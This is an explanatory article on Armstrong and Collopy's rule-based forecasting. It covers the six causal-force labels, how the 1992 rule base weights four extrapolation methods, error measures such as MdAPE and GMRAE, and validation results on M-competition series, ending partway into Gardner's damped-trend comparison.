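# Rule-based forecasting and causal-force labels for time series

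## Trend extrapolation and the six causal-force labels

Rule-based forecasting is a method for predicting time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a company's yearly sales. It combines several simple extrapolations (forecasts based only on the series' past values), and if-then rules set how much weight each one gets. Some of the rules depend on a person's judgment of whether outside factors are pushing the series up, pushing it down or drawing it back toward a mean. J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy, who devised the method, called this judgment a causal force.

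Through the 1980s, forecasters asked for ways to combine human judgment with statistical extrapolation. Collopy and Armstrong (1992) set out to develop such a method in *Rule-Based Forecasting*.

### One series, four forecasts

Take an invented product whose sales over five years, in thousands of units, were 100, 104, 108, 112 and 128.

The random walk forecasts no change, so it puts sales at 128 in year six and every year after. The reasoning, according to Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, is that past data carry no information about the direction of the next movement.

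A fitted line is the straight line closest to all five points by least squares. It has a slope of 6.4 a year and reaches 129.6 in year six and 161.6 in year eleven. Collopy and Armstrong call this slope the basic trend because it is calculated from the whole history.

Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing, leans toward the recent past. It keeps two running estimates, a level (where the series stands now) and a trend (how much it changes per year), and revises both with each new observation:

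- level = α × latest observation + (1 − α) × (previous level + previous trend)
- trend = γ × change in level + (1 − γ) × previous trend
- forecast for *m* years ahead = level + *m* × trend

The weights α and γ lie between 0 and 1, and software usually picks the values that best fit the past. With α at 1, the level is the last observation. With γ at 0.5, the trend stays at 4 a year through year four, then rises to 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10 after the jump of 16. Holt's method then forecasts 138 for year six and 128 + 6 × 10 = 188 for year eleven. Collopy and Armstrong call Holt's trend estimate the recent trend.

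Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping factor φ to Holt's method, so that each projected step is smaller than the one before. With φ at 0.9, a level of 128 in year five and a trend of 10 a year, forecast sales rise by 9, then 8.1, then about 7.3. They reach 137 in year six and about 170 in year eleven, and never pass 128 + 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 218. The full model also applies φ when it updates the trend, which this example leaves out. The textbook chapter *7.2 Trend methods* keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98, because lower values damp the trend very strongly and higher ones are nearly impossible to tell from no damping.

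| Method | Assumption about the trend | Year 6 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | There is none to project | 128 | 128 |
| Fitted line | The long-run trend continues | 129.6 | 161.6 |
| Holt's method | The recent trend continues unchanged | 138 | 188 |
| Damped trend | The recent trend continues but fades | 137 | 170 |

By year eleven the highest forecast is 60,000 units above the lowest, and the five numbers are not enough to determine which forecast is right. The jump in year five might reflect a one-off promotion or the start of a boom. Holt's method makes the strongest assumption of the four, that the series will keep its recent direction and pace for as long as the forecast runs. Gardner and McKenzie reported that, on a collection of 1,001 series, methods with a straight-line trend typically overshot at long horizons.

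A forecast can be wrong about the level without being wrong about the trend, and vice versa. The fitted line passes through 123,200 units in year five, nearly 5,000 below actual sales, because the early years pull it down. So its forecast for year six barely exceeds the latest figure, even though its trend is 6,400 units a year. The 99-rule base from 1992 therefore weights the methods' levels and trends in separate steps.

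The forecaster also has to choose a functional form. An additive series grows by constant amounts and a multiplicative one by constant percentages. If a series has gone from 100 to 110 in one period, an additive trend takes it to 210 ten periods later and a multiplicative trend takes it to about 285. Collopy and Armstrong based this choice on knowledge of the subject, and noted that many sales series change by percentages.

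A forecaster who doesn't know which method suits a series can average the methods' forecasts. This equal-weights combining gives about 162 for the invented product in year eleven. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) say in their handbook chapter *Rule-Based Forecasting* that the error of a combined forecast is almost always substantially lower than the average error of its components. Equal weighting is a hard benchmark to beat, but it gives Holt's forecast of 188 the same weight whether the product is a new phone or a fax machine.

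### Scoring a forecast

In an ex ante test, researchers hold back the latest observations, forecast them from the earlier ones, and compare the forecasts with the actual values. Collopy and Armstrong held back the last six years of each series, as Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had done in the M-competition, their 1982 comparison of extrapolation methods on 1,001 series.

Research on rule-based forecasting often uses two error measures. The absolute percentage error is the size of the error divided by the actual value, so a forecast of 120 against an actual 115 has an error of 5/115, or 4.3%. The MdAPE is the median of these errors across many series, so errors of 4%, 9% and 60% give an MdAPE of 9%. The median keeps one series with a very large error from dominating the result. It also reduces a bias in percentage errors, which favor low forecasts. If a series cannot go below zero, a forecast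 that is too low can be off by at most 100%, but one that is too high can be off by any amount.

The second measure, the GMRAE, shows whether a method beat the random walk. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) gives the example of a model that forecasts 120 where the random walk forecasts 105 and the actual value is 115. The relative absolute error is |120 − 115| / |105 − 115| = 5/10 = 0.50, so the model's error was half the random walk's. The GMRAE is the geometric mean of these ratios. For example, ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.25 on three series multiply to 0.5, whose cube root is 0.79. A GMRAE below 1 means the method beat the random walk. Because the ratio becomes very large when the random walk is almost exactly right, Armstrong and Collopy reset ratios below 0.01 to 0.01 and ratios above 10 to 10.

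The GMRAE has little to do with money, since cutting an error from 10 to 5 improves it as much as cutting one from 40 to 20. The MdAPE is less dependable on small samples. Armstrong and Collopy ranked eleven methods on different subsamples of annual series and checked how well the rankings agreed. They estimated that the MdAPE needs 55 series to give rankings as consistent as the GMRAE gives with 18. This matters for the 1992 rule base because its main results are MdAPEs on three validation samples of only 18, 36 and 36 series. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), Hyndman and Koehler note that Robert Fildes recommended the same two measures in 1992, and they propose one of their own.

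### The six labels

Forecasters bring in their knowledge of the product by assigning the series a causal force. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) defines causal forces as the cumulative directional effects of the factors that influence a series' trend. There are five kinds, plus a sixth label, "unknown", for series where the forecaster cannot tell. The table gives the direction of each force after an upward and a downward past trend, with the examples from the 2001 chapter.

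| Label | Direction if the trend has been up | Direction if the trend has been down | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales, macroeconomic data |
| Decay | Down | Down | Unit production costs |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Inventory as a percentage of sales |
| Regressing | Toward a known mean | Toward a known mean | Percentage of male births, athletic performance |
| Supporting | Up | Down | Real estate prices |
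| Unknown | ? | ? | Exchange rates |

Growth and decay forces push a series in one direction regardless of its recent trend. A firm actively selling into a favorable market has growth forces on its unit sales even in a bad year, and the cost of making a technical product has decay forces even when it has just risen. Opposing forces push against the trend. When inventories climb, carrying costs lead managers to cut them, and when inventories run low, service suffers and managers rebuild them. The 1993 paper gives personnel loss rates as another example, because organizations improve pay when too many people leave and let it slip when few do. Regressing forces move a series toward a particular value. For a baseball player three games into the season, that value might be his own past batting average or, if he is a newcomer, the average of new players.

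The "unknown" label applies when the forecaster knows little about what drives the series, or knows the factors but not the direction of their combined effect. Collopy and Armstrong (1992) instructed forecasters to specify a force only when it is obvious.

A series' label can change, as when a company withdraws marketing support and turns growth into decay, or when immunization curbs an epidemic that at first spread freely. Armstrong and colleagues show how much the label matters with a series on mail sent by members of the US Congress. Growth seemed to them the obvious label. If a rule change in 1976 had made members pay for their own mailings, the label would have been decay, and the same history would have produced a very different forecast.

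The supporting label describes a series whose trend reinforces itself, which is also what Holt's method assumes. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2001 that they had not yet encountered a series with supporting forces among the hundreds they had worked with. They struggled to think of examples, and offered fashion crazes and neighborhoods where rising prices themselves make people want to live there. The 1993 table lists real estate prices with a question mark.

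The data for the 1993 paper contain a small exception. The two authors coded 126 annual series from the M-competition. They set 22 aside because they could not identify the forces, and called another 25 unclear because they disagreed, one of them changed his coding three months later, or one of them felt unsure. Two of the 25 unclear series (8%) got the supporting label, and none of the 79 clear series did.

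It is unclear how much this finding proves. A rising series with growth forces looks just like a rising series with supporting forces until the trend turns down, and 96% of the 79 clear series had upward trends. 92% of them were labeled growth from general knowledge of the subject, and the data could hardly have shown these labels to be wrong. The claim is best read as one about how the world works, that sales rise because firms push them and seldom merely because they have been rising. This is plausible for the economic data used but applies less to fads or speculative markets.

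### Consistent and contrary series

A series is consistent if its trend runs in the direction of its causal force and contrary if its trend runs against it. Later papers call consistent series "reinforcing". Armstrong and Collopy list four contrary cases: a falling trend with growth forces, a rising trend with decay forces, a trend away from the mean in a regressing series, and any series with opposing forces. Since a series has both a basic trend and a recent one, it can be contrary on only one of them, as when sales have risen for twenty years but fallen for the last three.

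The label affects how a forecaster should use the five numbers above. If they are unit sales of a product in a growing market, the series is consistent and there is a case for projecting the trend. If they are warehouse stocks that managers want to keep level, the same rise is a reason to expect a fall, and even the random walk forecast of 128 may be too high.

Armstrong and Collopy use a French inventory series from the M-competition as an illustration. Holt's method carried the recent rise upward, while the random walk projected no change. Over the next six years, the error of Holt's method was about 1.7 times that of the random walk. They chose this one series to make the point, but they also tested the idea on several sets of data, and the rule against extrapolating contrary trends depends on those results.

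### Why a label and not a causal model

Forecasters usually bring causes into a forecast with an econometric model. They list the variables that drive sales, measure them, estimate the effect of each and use those estimates to forecast. Armstrong and Collopy asked for less information than this, partly because a forecaster may not know what the variables are. Someone can be confident that the net effect of these causes is to push a product category's sales up without knowing how much comes from better products, wider distribution, more advertising, lower prices, a shortage of some substitute or a larger number of buyers.

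The other reason is the amount of work. Even with a known list of variables, somebody has to collect the data, which may not exist, estimate the effects, and then forecast the variables themselves, which can be harder than forecasting sales directly. A company that tracks thousands of items in stock cannot do this for each one. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a person who knows the field can label a series in under a minute. The label usually lasts for years.

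The label "growth" gives a direction but no rate, so the forecaster still has to estimate the rate from the history of the series and cannot tell from the label that a market is about to grow twice as fast as before. A single label also fits badly where forces conflict. Armstrong and Collopy conceded this about the French inventories, which managers hold down but inflation and economic development push up. Armstrong and colleagues expected econometric models to forecast better than rule-based forecasting when there is enough budget, data on the causal variables are available and large changes lie ahead. In 2001, however, they knew of no study that had worked out when rule-based forecasting, the cheaper method, does as well.

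## How the 1992 rule base builds a forecast

To turn a label such as "growth" into a forecast, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each extrapolation. In 1992, Collopy and Armstrong published all 99 of their if-then rules for setting these weights. The rules combine four methods: the random walk, the fitted line, Holt's method and Brown's linear exponential smoothing, which, like Holt's method, follows the recent trend.

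### Where the rules came from

Earlier research offered general advice, such as keeping methods simple and being cautious about trends when uncertainty is high. It rarely specified when or how strongly to apply this advice, so the two authors asked other forecasters.

In *Expert Opinions About Extrapolation and the Mystery of the Overlooked Discontinuities*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) report on a questionnaire they sent in May 1988 to 100 people who had given talks at the 1987 International Symposium on Forecasting. Many of the 49 who replied had no firm views. Across 12 guidelines for extrapolation, they chose "neither agree nor disagree" 38% of the time. On whether simpler models do better on highly random series, 44% had no opinion, 32% agreed and 24% disagreed.

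The answers were more useful on which features of a series to look at. Among people with an opinion, 97% thought the recent trend mattered for short-range forecasts, 81% thought the overall trend mattered for long-range ones, and 92% thought abrupt changes mattered. The finding about abrupt changes surprised the authors, who checked 28 books in Armstrong's library and found that almost all of them, including his own, ignored such changes. Of the 99 rules, 11 involve abrupt changes.

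To turn "abrupt changes matter" into a numerical rule, Collopy worked with five experts: Armstrong, Christopher Chatfield, Robert Fildes, Spyros Makridakis and Steven Schnaars. He first interviewed them about their methods, but this produced few usable rules. He then gave each of them plots of six series and recorded them thinking aloud as they forecast.

*Toward computer-aided forecasting systems* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1989) describes a pilot with two experts and six monthly series. One expert listed the arguments for and against continuing each trend, which he called his "Ben Franklin approach". For a series that had grown steadily until some unsettling points near the end, he gave equal weight to a trend method and no-change forecasts. When he saw the actual values, he said he had got nervous, "but not nervous enough."

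Most of the 99 rules came from sessions with experts. One expert, for example, would rely more on the last observation if the recent pattern looked suspicious, so rule 46 shifts 10 percentage points of weight to the random walk in that case. The developers often had to guess the size of an adjustment. Armstrong and colleagues recall an expert who wanted to reduce an irregular trend by a "fair amount". They started with 25% a year, tried values from 15% to 35% on 18 series, and moved toward values that improved accuracy while staying close to the first guess.

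Collopy and Armstrong calibrated the first version on 36 annual series from the M-competition. They compared the rule-based forecasts with forecasts they had drawn by eye, and looked for an explanation wherever the two differed substantially. They also removed rules one at a time or in groups to see what changed. This process took hundreds of runs. After each of the first two validation tests, they added the test series to the calibration set, so the published rules are based on 90 series.

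That is still a thin basis for 99 interacting rules, some of which never applied to any series. The rules also depended more on the authors' own judgment than the phrase "five experts" suggests, since Armstrong was one of the five and the authors kept only rules that made sense to them.

### Cleaning the data and describing the series

The first five rules prepare the history. Rule 1 deletes early years that came from a different process, such as a product's start-up period. Rule 2 takes logarithms if the series is multiplicative. Rule 3 adjusts observations the analyst knows are irregular, and rule 5 pulls an outlier back to two standard deviations from the fitted line.

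Rule 4 adjusts an unusual last observation, which can cause large forecast errors because most of the methods rely on it. The rule replaces the observation with the average of itself and the rule-based forecast made for that year from the earlier data. The authors give the example of General Motors' annual sales, whose history in the M-competition stops in 1970. Before looking at the later figures, they judged from the plot that something unusual must have happened that year. They then learned that a strike had cost the company 20% of its annual sales.

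They adjusted the 1970 figure for the strike and marked it as unusual, which triggered rule 4. If the adjusted figure were 20 and the forecast from the 1969 data were 26 (invented numbers), the series would end at 23. They found that rule 4 substantially affected the forecast, more than their own adjustment for the strike did. They chose a multiplicative form because an additive model began the forecast with a drop in level.

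According to Armstrong and colleagues, the result was more accurate than Holt's method and the other M-competition methods on this series. But this is one example they picked, and rule 4 applied to only two of their series, so they had little chance to calibrate it.

The later rules depend on 18 features of the series. The computer works out eight, including the directions of the basic and recent trends and whether the basic trend is statistically significant. The analyst judges six more from a plot, such as whether the series has jumped in level or the recent trend is unstable. The last four come from knowledge of the subject: the causal force, the functional form, any cycles, and adjustments for unusual events.

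Later papers give the number of features as 28. Armstrong and colleagues expanded the list for their 2001 chapter, keeping most of the original 18 and adding items such as seasonality, missing observations, and whether the series is a start-up. Some additions, such as the forecast horizon and a disagreement between the basic and recent trends, were already conditions in the 1992 rules but did not count as features. *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge* (Adya, Collopy and colleagues, 2000) attributes all 28 to the 1992 system, but the appendix to the 1992 paper defines only 18.

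### Two models, each with a level and a trend

The rule base builds a short-range and a long-range model of each series because different factors can matter over different periods. Car sales over the next year, for example, may depend on a price cut or a new advertising campaign, but over six years they depend more on design, reliability and trade restrictions. Each model has a level and a trend, both calculated as weighted averages of the four methods' estimates.

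The short-range level starts at 20% random walk, 40% Holt's and 40% Brown's. The fitted line gets no weight because its level lags behind the data, as it did for the invented product. Signs of instability shift weight to the random walk. Past jumps in level add 10 points, and an unstable recent trend adds 30. The long-range level starts from the same weights, then moves 5 points from the random walk to the fitted line if the basic trend has been steady.

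The causal-force label has a small effect on the level. The rules compare the last observation with the forecast made for it a year earlier and add part of the difference to the level. They add 15% of the difference if the observation differed from the forecast in the direction of the causal force, 12.5% if the force is unknown, and 10% if the observation differed in the opposite direction.

Rule 15 also uses the label to adjust α, the weight in Brown's method that controls how strongly the level follows the latest observation. It applies if the causal force and the recent trend point the same way and the series is very smooth, meaning that the fitted line accounts for more than 90% of its variation (R² above 0.9). The rule adds 0.1 to the short-range α, but this rarely changes much because α starts at 0.7 × R² and rule 17 caps it at 0.7. With an R² of 0.95, for example, α rises only from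 0.665 to 0.7 unless another rule has lowered it first. Adya and colleagues count 34 rules that only set the smoothing weights for Brown's method.

The trend is where the label has most of its effect. Rule 39 sets the short-range starting weights at 0% for the random walk, 20% for the fitted line, 40% for Holt's and 40% for Brown's. Nine more rules then adjust these weights:

| Rule | Condition | Change, in percentage points |
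|---|---|---|
| 40 | Causal force unknown | 5 from fitted line to random walk |
| 41 | Basic and recent trends differ in direction, or they agree but run against the causal force | 15 from the other methods to random walk |
| 42 | Basic and recent trends differ, and the basic trend is not changing | 20 from Holt's and Brown's to fitted line |
| 43 | Causal force runs against the basic trend | 30 from fitted line to Holt's and Brown's |
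| 44 | Last six movements all in the same direction | 10 from fitted line to Holt's and Brown's |
| 45 | Recent trend unstable | 20 from Holt's and Brown's to random walk |
| 46 | Suspicious recent pattern | 10 from the other methods to random walk |
| 47 | Basic trend not statistically significant | 5 from fitted line to random walk |
| 48 | Last observation unusual | 10 from Holt's and Brown's to fitted line |

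Weight on the random walk shrinks the combined trend, because the random walk's trend is zero. With 15% on the random walk and the other 85% on methods that all estimate growth of 10 units a year, the combined trend is 8.5 units a year.

The long-range trend goes through the same ten rules, followed by a few more. If the basic trend has not been changing, rule 85 moves 15 points from Holt's and Brown's to the fitted line. If the basic and recent trends point in different directions, rule 86 takes 10 points off the fitted line. If the basic trend has been changing, rule 87 moves 25 points away from the fitted line, 20 to the random walk and 5 to Brown's.

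Rule 88 handles regressing series by replacing most of the trend with a path back to the mean:

new trend = 0.2 × T + 0.8 × (M − L) / (P − R)

T is the long-range trend from the earlier rules, M is the mean and L is the current level. P is the number of years the series usually takes to return from an extreme to the mean, and R is the number of years it has already been returning. Suppose a series stands at 130 with a mean of 100, and the earlier rules give it a trend of +5 a year. If the return usually takes ten years and five have passed, the new trend is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−30/5) = −3.8 a year. The paper also limits R relative to half of P, so that the forecast moves cautiously toward the mean.

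### Damping the long-range trend and blending the models

The rules damp only the long-range trend. They add up a damping factor D from several sources:

- 5% if the causal force is unknown (rule 89)
- 5% if the basic and recent trends differ in direction (rule 90)
- 5% for each of the two trends that runs against the causal force (rule 91)
- (1 − R²)/B if the long-range trend agrees with the causal force, and twice that if it does not (rule 92)
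- 5% for a suspicious pattern (rule 93) and 10% for an unstable recent trend (rule 94)

B is the blend period, which rule 96 sets at six years for annual data. Rule 95 multiplies the trend by (1 − D)^(h−1) for a forecast *h* years ahead. With D at 5%, the forecast uses the full trend in year one, 95% of it in year two and about 90% in year three.

Rule 97 then mixes the two models. Its formula simplifies to a long-range share of (h − 1)/B, where h is the forecast year and B is the length of the blend period in years. With a six-year blend period, the forecast for year one comes entirely from the short-range model, and the long-range share rises to 17% in year two, 50% in year four and 83% in year six. According to the paper's explanation of the rule, the share reaches 100% in the last year of the blend period, but under the formula it reaches 100% a year later.

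Two more rules apply if the short-range and long-range trends point in opposite directions. If the causal force agrees with the long-range trend, rule 98 moves the forecast to the long-range model more quickly. If the force agrees with the short-range trend, rule 99 slows this move. If the force is unknown, the standard blend applies.

### One series with different labels

In an invented example, an additive annual series has a level of 150. It rose for years but has recently been falling. The fitted line gives a trend of +6 a year, Holt's method gives −3 and Brown's gives −1. The R² is 0.7, the basic trend is statistically significant, and the analyst sees no instability. A stricter analyst might call the recent fall a suspicious pattern, which would increase both the damping and the weight on the random walk.

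The published rules leave some details open, so the calculation needs a few assumptions:

- The rules apply in numerical order.
- Where a rule takes weight from several methods or gives it to several, they share it equally.
- Damping percentages add up, and each year's step shrinks separately, as in a damped trend.
- An unknown force doesn't trigger rule 43, but it gets the doubled term in rule 92.
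- The level is 150 in both models, whatever the label.

With the growth label, rule 41 applies because the basic and recent trends disagree. It moves 5 percentage points from each of the other three methods to the random walk, giving it a weight of 15%. Rule 42 then moves 20 points to the fitted line, leaving weights of 15% random walk, 35% fitted line, 25% Holt's and 25% Brown's. The short-range trend is 0.35 × 6 − 0.25 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.1 a year. Taking the 15 points in proportion to the methods' weights, rather than equally, would change the final weights by at most 2 points.

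For the long-range trend, rule 85 raises the weight on the fitted line to 50% and rule 86 brings it back to 40%, giving a trend of about 1.6 a year. The damping factor is 15%, made up of 5% because the trends disagree, 5% because the recent trend runs against the growth force, and 5% (0.3/6) from the R² term.

With the unknown label, rule 40 moves 5 points of weight from the fitted line to the random walk and leaves the other weights unchanged. Damping rises to 20%. The table also includes the decay label for comparison.

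| | Growth | Unknown | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range weights (random walk / line / Holt's / Brown's) | 15 / 35 / 25 / 25 | 20 / 30 / 25 / 25 | 15 / 5 / 40 / 40 |
| Short-range trend per year | +1.1 | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Long-range weights, rounded | 18 / 40 / 21 / 21 | 23 / 35 / 21 / 21 | 18 / 10 / 36 / 36 |
| Long-range trend per year | +1.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Damping factor | 15% | 20% | 15% |
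| Forecast, year 1 | 151.1 | 150.8 | 148.7 |
| Forecast, year 6 | 156.5 | 154.7 | 145.8 |

Switching from growth to unknown changes the six-year forecast by less than 2 units, because the basic trend already points up and the rules treat the disagreement between the two trends much the same whether or not the analyst knows the force. Switching to decay lowers the forecast by almost 11 units, mainly because rule 43 moves 30 points from the rising fitted line to the two falling methods. All three forecasts lie well inside the range of the single methods. Continuing the fitted line's trend from 150 would give 186 in year six, and continuing Holt's would give 132.

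The result for growth depends on how one reads rule 86. Its condition mentions only a disagreement between the trends, but its explanation refers to cases where the causal factors are unknown. If the rule applies only in those cases, the forecast with the growth label rises to about 159 and the gap between growth and unknown widens to more than 4 units.

### The decision tree and the printed rules

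Armstrong and Collopy count 23 of the 99 rules as depending on causal forces. Their 1993 paper condenses the reasoning behind these rules into a decision tree with six outcomes. The table compares the tree with the short-range trend and long-range damping that the printed rules give when no instability features are present. The letter *u* stands for the (1 − R²)/B term in rule 92, which is 1.7% for a series with an R² of 0.9.

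| Situation | Random walk, tree | Random walk, rules | Damping, tree | Damping, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends agree with the force | None | 0% | None | u |
| Only the recent trend is contrary | None | 15% | Moderate | 10% + u |
| Only the basic trend is contrary | None | 15% | Moderate | 10% + u |
| Both trends are contrary | Considerable | 15% | Strong | 10% + 2u |
| Force unknown, trends agree | Modest | 5% | Moderate | 5% + 2u |
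| Force unknown, trends differ | Modest | 20% | Strong | 10% + 2u |

(The entries for a single contrary trend assume that the combined long-range trend still runs in the direction of the force.)

The damping columns match well. A consistent series gets no random-walk weight and almost no damping, so its trend continues nearly in full. The random-walk columns match less well, because rule 41 adds the same 15 points whether one trend is contrary or both are. The tree in the 2001 chapter is closer to the rules for a single contrary trend, where it specifies some weight on the random walk, but it still specifies a heavy weight when both trends are contrary, and 15% is too low to count as heavy.

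When Adya and colleagues converted the original program to another language, they found ten rules whose wording in the 1992 paper differed from the code. Six of the errors were in the paper and four were in the code. *Corrections to rule-based forecasting* (2000) lists the changes and reports that they did not noticeably improve accuracy. Still, anyone who applies the printed rules by hand may get a slightly different forecast from the one the 1992 program would have produced.

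The printed rules may also explain why the congressional mail forecast changes so much when the label changes from growth to decay. In a simplified series, the fitted line, Holt's method and Brown's method all estimate a rise of 10 units a year, with an R² of 0.9. With the growth label, the series is classed as consistent, and the forecast rises by 58 units over six years. With the decay label, both trends are classed as contrary, so the rules put 15% of the weight on the random walk and damp the long-range trend by about 13% a year, and the forecast rises by 39 units.

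The decay label reduces the projected rise by about a third, but the forecast still goes up. If Congress had started charging members for their mail in 1976, a forecaster might have expected the volume to fall at once. The trend rules alone would not have produced a forecast of an immediate fall on a steadily rising series like this one.

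## Accuracy on 126 annual series, and the damped-trend challenge

Because so many rules interact, only a test on later data can show whether the rule base forecasts better than a simple average. Collopy and Armstrong ran such a test on 126 annual series, about 70% of the annual data in the M-competition. They forecast the six held-back years of each series from one starting point.

About a third of the series described whole economies and another third individual organizations. The rest covered industries and populations. The median series had 21 observations, which left 15 for fitting. The data suited a method that projects trends because 87% of the series had a rising basic trend, 83% had a statistically significant one, and the two authors gave 68% the growth label.

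### Three tests of a changing rule base

The authors ran three validation tests, on sets of 18, 36 and 36 series. They retuned the rules between tests because they wanted to evaluate the process of building a rule base, so each result comes from a somewhat different rule base. The 99 published rules are the version from the third test.

The main benchmark was the M-competition's equal-weights combination, which averages five smoothing methods on annual data. The authors also calculated the error of a "typical method", the middle performer among nine methods that experts had proposed for these data. This is roughly the error to expect from picking one method without knowing which will do best. The table shows the MdAPEs, in percent, from the handbook chapter by Armstrong and colleagues. The rows for all 90 series average the three medians, weighted by the number of series.

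| Forecast | Rule base | Equal weights | Typical method | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead, set 1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 year ahead, set 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 1 year ahead, set 3 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 1 year ahead, all 90 series | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 6 years ahead, set 1 | 13.0 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 30.1 |
| 6 years ahead, set 2 | 9.1 | 21.9 | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| 6 years ahead, set 3 | 14.2 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 25.2 |
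| 6 years ahead, all 90 series | 11.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 26.0 |

The rule base's error was 13% lower than that of equal weights one year ahead (14% if calculated from the rounded figures) and 42% lower six years ahead.

Collopy and Armstrong checked these differences with the Wilcoxon matched-pairs test, which compares two methods series by series. They tested each of the three validation sets at one year, at six years and over all six years together. All nine tests favored the rule base, and five were significant at the 5% level. Pooling the three sets gave p-values of 0.009 at one year, 0.001 at six years and 0.006 over all six years.

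The 42% is an average of six-year advantages over equal weights of 43% in the first set, 58% in the second and 23% in the third. With so few series in each set, chance could explain much of that spread. Still, 23% is the fairer figure to quote for the published version of the rules, because that version achieved it in its own test. In the third set, the rule base was more accurate than equal weights on 22 of the 36 series (61%), but it did worse on the mean percentage error, which gives more influence to a few large misses.

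Equal weighting was also a weaker benchmark at six years than at one, with a six-year error of 20.7% against the typical method's 19.0%. One likely reason is that two of its five components, single exponential smoothing and a variant with an adaptive smoothing weight, project no trend. The average therefore underprojected growth in a sample where most series were growing. The rule base puts no weight on the random walk's trend when a series is consistent, so some of its advantage probably came from projecting more of the trend. The rule base's six-year error was 37% lower than the typical method's.

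### When the rules helped

Before analyzing the results, the authors listed the conditions in which they expected the rule base to do best: a significant trend, low uncertainty, a stable history and good knowledge of the subject. They then applied the final rules to all 126 series. For each series, they divided the method's error over the six years by the random walk's, and the table gives the median ratio for each group. As with the GMRAE, a value below 1 means the method beat the random walk.

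| Condition | Series | Equal weights | Rule base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal force known | 104 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Causal force unknown | 22 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Basic trend significant | 104 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Basic trend not significant | 22 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Low variation around the trend | 100 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| High variation around the trend | 26 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| No signs of instability | 19 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
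| One sign | 39 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Two signs | 48 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| More than two signs | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The rule base's error was 23% lower than that of equal weights where the causal force was known, and about the same where it was unknown. The second result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who had expected the rules drawn from earlier forecasting research to help even without a label. They noted that 22 series are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

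The rule base did little harm in unfavorable conditions. On the 22 series without a significant trend, its error was about the same as the random walk's, while the error of Holt's method was 50% greater than the random walk's. This is expected, because the cautious rules shift weight to the random walk when the trend is doubtful.

The final rules had already been tuned on 90 of the 126 series, so the analysis was not a test on entirely new data. It also covered only one condition at a time. A company's sales in a growing market may have a known force, a significant trend and a smooth history together, and the table cannot show which of these produced the gain.

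Collopy and Armstrong acknowledged further limits. They had only general knowledge of the subjects, and titles such as "Company Data" gave them little information. They made all the judgments about features themselves and shared a common experience, so they had not shown that other people would judge the same way. Because other researchers had studied the M-competition data extensively, Collopy and Armstrong may have learned lessons that hold only for those series. They also did not know how the rules would perform on short histories or on quarterly and monthly data.

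### Letting a program identify the features

Armstrong and colleagues report that two coders each needed five to eight minutes per series to judge the features by hand, or 21 to 34 hours in total for the 126 series.

Vokurka, Flores and Pearce (1996), in *Automatic feature identification and graphical support in rule-based forecasting*, gave the same 126 series to a program that identified the features itself. Its rules then selected a method for each series: simple exponential smoothing, the damped trend, classical decomposition (which separates a series into parts such as trend and seasonality) or a combination of all three. In a second procedure, a person compared the methods on a graph, two at a time, and chose one.

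According to the paper's abstract, the automatic version's error on six-year-ahead forecasts was 15% lower than that of equal weights and 33% lower than the random walk's. Gardner (1999) reprinted the figures in more detail in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, where these percentages match the median error over all six years together: 10.5% for the automatic version, 12.4% for equal weights and 15.7% for the random walk. In year six alone, the automatic version's error was 19% lower than that of equal weights.

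The abstract reports a further improvement when a person chose the method, but Armstrong and colleagues say that user intervention brought no substantial improvement. In the reprinted figures, human choice improved accuracy at longer horizons. It lowered the median error over all six years from 10.5% to 8.4%, but slightly raised the error at one year ahead, from 3.4% to 3.6%.

Vokurka and colleagues found no significant difference between their program and the 1992 rule base, but this is weak evidence that the two were equally accurate. On the 90 validation series, the program's six-year error was 17.0%, against 11.9% for the rule base. The program used only the numerical data, and the lack of causal-force labels may explain part of the gap. But the program also used different methods, and it selected a method for each series, whereas the 1992 rules weighted four, so the comparison cannot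 isolate the effect of the labels.

A later study made fewer changes at once. In *Automatic Identification of Time Series Features for Rule-Based Forecasting*, Adya, Collopy and colleagues (2001) automated the detection of six features, including outliers, jumps in level and unstable recent trends, and compared the resulting forecasts with those from hand coding on 122 of the same series. Accuracy was similar for 30% of the series, and the rest were evenly split between better and worse forecasts. The program generally agreed with the human coders except on functional form, but it flagged more series as having a given feature. Software could therefore do much of the inspection of plots, at least on these data.

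### One damped-trend model against 99 rules

Everette Gardner, who had introduced the damped trend with McKenzie, asked whether that method alone could do as well as the rule-based systems. The four methods in the 1992 rule base did not include it. Vokurka and colleagues included it but fitted it in the usual way, by minimizing the mean squared error.

Gardner instead fitted the model to minimize the mean absolute deviation, the average size of its one-step errors. Squaring the errors gives large ones more influence. If the errors are 1, 1 and 10, the largest makes up 83% of their sum, but its square makes up 98% of the sum of squares. Because both earlier studies had scored forecasts by absolute errors, Gardner chose in advance to fit the model the same way.

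For each series, he chose the smoothing weights and the damping factor between 0 and 1 that gave the best fit. If the model's error for a past year fell outside 95% limits, he replaced that observation with the model's forecast and refitted the model. He did this once per series and then forecast the six held-back years.

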